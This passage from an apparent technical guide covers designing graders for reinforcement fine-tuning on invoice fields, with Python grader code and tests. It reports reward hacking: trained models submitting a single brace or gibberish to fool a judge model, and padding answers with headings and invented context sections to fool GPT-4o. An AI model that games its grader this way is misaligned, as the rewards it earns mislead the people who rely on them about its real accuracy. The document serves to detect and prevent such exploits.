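| Accepts wrong answers less than 10% off | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts wrong answers less than 100% off | 66.9 | 50.8 |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |

Accepting numbers that were nearly right did much more damage than accepting half of all wrong answers at random. By about step 50, the model whose grader accepted nearly right numbers was getting credit for almost every answer, so the scores no longer distinguished right from wrong and its progress stalled. The pattern held with three random seeds and in a larger model. When Egashira and colleagues started from a model that already followed instructions, accuracy fell during training at most of the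 tolerances they tried and stalled at 0.01%. They suspect that this model could already produce nearly right answers. Customers of hosted services also start from capable models, so this result is more relevant to them than the other results.

Wrong rejections did less harm because the model could avoid the rejected format and continue learning. Randomly rejecting half the right answers still lowered OLMo3-7B's score by 13.5 points within the 500 training steps. If a grader rejects every answer to one kind of question, the model can't learn to answer that kind.

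The closest match to Egashira and colleagues' faulty grader is a fuzzy grader with a pass threshold, which gives a near miss the same 1 as the right answer. A raw similarity score gives a near miss slightly less than an exact copy of the reference, so some pressure towards the right digit remains. Textual closeness also differs from numerical closeness, since "$9,350.00" is one digit away from "$4,350.00" but more than twice the amount. The experiment shows that reliably giving credit to almost-right answers is dangerous, but it doesn't measure how large the effect would be under edit distance.

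Systematic errors don't always hurt. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming tests that accepted some wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), reports that these tests inflated the training reward but left accuracy on stricter tests unchanged. They conclude that the harm depends less on how often a grader errs than on whether the model can find and repeat the error. A model that reads documents produces near misses without any training, so near misses meet this condition from the start. A customer should therefore prefer a grader that rejects a few right formats to one that rewards wrong values.

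### Handing the decision to another model

A language model judge can recognize "three hours" as 180 minutes without a written conversion rule, but the model being trained can learn to exploit it. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to judge answers, which improved its accuracy on a fixed set of examples. When they used it to recheck rejected answers during training, the reward jumped after about 450 steps while real accuracy fell. The model being trained had learned to submit a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or long gibberish, and the judge accepted both.

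Larger judges have failed too. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes 16 training runs with different models and rewards. In one, a four-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o as its judge learned to wrap its answers in headings, bullet points and invented "Key context" sections. On 150 factual questions outside its training data, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of its answers correct, but a crude text comparison found the reference answer or its significant words in only 6.7%. Five repeated gradings gave nearly the same result, so inconsistent grading doesn't explain the gap. The exploit appeared in one run, which shows that this can happen but not that it is common. Su never saw it again after switching to a much shorter grading prompt.

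*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) found a similar problem with judges that score medical and scientific answers against a list of criteria. Scores from weak judges showed large gains that a panel of three stronger models didn't confirm. Using stronger judges reduced the exploitation but didn't end it.

A model judge is worth using when rules can't cover the right answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that a strong model judge becomes much more important when answers are hard to verify, which invoice totals are not. If rules still reject too many right answers, a sensible approach is to apply the rules first and consult a model only about the answers they reject, as Huang and colleagues did. Before training, over 98% of the answers that their combined grader accepted were right. For amounts and doses, though, adding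 the missing format to the rules is cheaper and avoids the risk that headings or gibberish will lead a model to accept a wrong answer.

### Which check suits which field

| Field | Suitable check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier, such as an account number or diagnosis code | Equality after removing optional spaces and punctuation | One changed character can point to a different account or disease |
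| Amount of money | Equality of the number and the currency | A small error still makes the payment wrong |
| Quantity with a unit | Equality after conversion to one unit, or a tolerance that the measurement justifies | The number means nothing without its unit |
| Date | Equality as year, month and day | Neighbouring dates look alike, and one date has many forms |
| Person or drug name | Equality of identifiers, or a list of approved aliases | Spelling can't separate a typo from another name |
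| Verbatim quotation | The quotation must occur in the source, then partial credit for overlap with the reference passage | Invented wording should fail, but finding part of the passage is progress |
| Transcription of speech or pages | Edit distance, with separate exact tests for important figures | Each correct word is useful by itself |
| Free text | A model judge with clear criteria, plus exact checks on any figures | Right answers have too many forms to list |

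Many tasks mix these fields, and a single grader can treat them differently. Averaging the scores, as in OpenAI's name and email example, still gives up to 0.5 to a record with the wrong email. The formulas for combined graders also support multiplication, which can turn an exact check into a gate. For an invoice with a total and a description copied from the page, a suitable formula is

total × (0.8 + 0.2 × description),

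where "total" is 0 or 1 and "description" is a similarity score. A wrong total now earns 0 whatever the description says, and a right one earns at least 0.8.

The gate catches errors only in the fields it checks. If it checked only the email and the name earned similarity credit, "Joan Doe" with John Doe's email would score 0.975, higher than the 0.9375 it gets from the average. Similarity credit should therefore go only to text where a small error does little harm.

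Putting every field in the gate makes rewards scarce. Suppose an invoice has ten fields and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, independently. It gets all ten right on 0.6% of attempts, and 95% of groups of eight attempts contain no fully correct one. Scoring by the fraction of exactly correct fields, like the unit-test reward for olmOCR 2, avoids this. A customer can keep the gate for the one or two fields that would make the record useless if wrong.

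Numerical tolerances need similar care. One of the graders Xin tested accepted any number within 0.01% of the reference. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer from 10,000 up. On a million-dollar invoice, the same rule would accept an error of $100. It is safer to require amounts of money to match to the cent. For a measured quantity, the tolerance should be based on the precision of the measurement, since the results of Egashira and colleagues suggest that a model may learn to use whatever margin the grader allows.

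### A grader for the invoice total

The following Python grader checks one amount and its currency. It expects the model to return a JSON object with a field called "total".

```python
import re
import unicodedata
from decimal import Decimal

CODES = {"$": "USD", "USD": "USD", "€": "EUR", "EUR": "EUR"}
SYMBOL = r"USD|EUR|[$€]"
NUMBER = r"-? ?(\d{1,3}(,\d{3})+|\d+)(\.\d+)?"

def parse(value, default=None):
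    text = unicodedata.normalize("NFKC", str(value))
    text = text.replace("\u2212", "-").upper().strip().rstrip(".")
    found = {CODES[s] for s in re.findall(SYMBOL, text)} or {default}
    number = re.sub(SYMBOL, " ", text).strip()
    if len(found) > 1 or not re.fullmatch(NUMBER, number):
        return None
    return Decimal(re.sub("[, ]", "", number)), found.pop()

def grade(sample, item):
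    default = item.get("default_currency")
    answer = parse(sample["output_json"]["total"], default)
    target = parse(item["reference_answer"], default)
    return float(answer is not None and answer == target)
```

The `parse` function cleans the text, finds the currency and requires the rest to be a single number. An answer that lists two amounts therefore fails, which blocks the padding that `token_set_ratio` rewards. A currency code with no amount also fails. The function returns the number as an exact decimal, along with the currency, and `grade` compares both.

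Two choices in the code depend on the customer's documents. An answer without a currency fails unless the data supply a default, and a default makes sense only if every invoice uses the same currency. The number pattern follows the American convention, so it reads "1.480" as 1.48 rather than 1,480 and rejects "1.480,00". A company with German invoices would change the pattern or tell the model which format to use.

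OpenAI gives a score of 0 if a Python grader crashes, so a missing field needs no special handling. However, a fault in the grader looks the same as a wrong answer. This code also returns 0 for every answer if it can't parse the reference. Before training, the customer should run `parse` on all the stored references and correct any that fail.

### Testing before training and watching during it

Constructed answers like those suggested for text graders make a strict test if every right answer must score higher than every wrong one. The code below generates every possible one-digit error.

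```python
reference = "1,480.00 EUR"
right = ["1480 EUR", "EUR 1480", "€1,480.00", "1480.00 eur."]
wrong = ["1,480.00 USD", "1,233.33 EUR", "-1,480.00 EUR", "1,480.00",
         "EUR", "", "1,480.00 EUR 1,233.33 EUR"]
wrong += [reference[:i] + d + reference[i + 1:]
          for i, c in enumerate(reference) if c.isdigit()
          for d in "0123456789" if d != c]

def score(text):
    return grade({"output_json": {"total": text}},
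                 {"reference_answer": reference})

assert min(map(score, right)) > max(map(score, wrong))
```

The grader gives 1 to all four right answers and 0 to all 61 wrong ones. RapidFuzz's basic ratio would fail the test because it gives the right answer "EUR 1480" only 0.40 but gives 0.96 to the wrong answer "-1,480.00 EUR", which turns a bill into a credit.

Language models used as graders can also misgrade empty answers. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) tested a model-based answer grader on constructed cases that included integers off by one, added punctuation, extra zeros and empty answers. The grader graded the off-by-one integers correctly, and all three of its errors were on empty answers.

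Invented cases cover only the mistakes that someone expects. A customer should also run the grader on a few hundred answers from the untrained model and read the ones it rejects. These will probably include right answers in unexpected forms. For example, the code above rejects "1480 euros" because it recognizes only the currency code and symbol.

Gupta and Joshi recommend recording a more trustworthy measure alongside the training reward, and measuring the grader's errors on the model's own answers at the start and end of training. If the reward includes any similarity credit, the normalized exact check on held-out documents can be the more trustworthy measure. Answer length is also worth plotting, because padding appeared in both OpenAI's medical example and Su's run.

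If the exact check is itself the reward, its results have to be compared with those of a separate checker. Cai and colleagues estimate wrong rejections during training by sending a random sample of the rejected answers to a second checker. Suppose the grader accepts 600 of 1,000 answers, and a person rereads 40 of the 400 rejections and finds that 6 are right. At that rate, about 60 of the 400 rejections are wrong, so the grader misses about 60 of 660 right answers, or 9%, assuming the 600 it accepted are right. The six answers also show which formats to add to the rules. After each change to the rules, the customer should rerun the whole test, because a rule that admits a new right format can also admit a wrong value.
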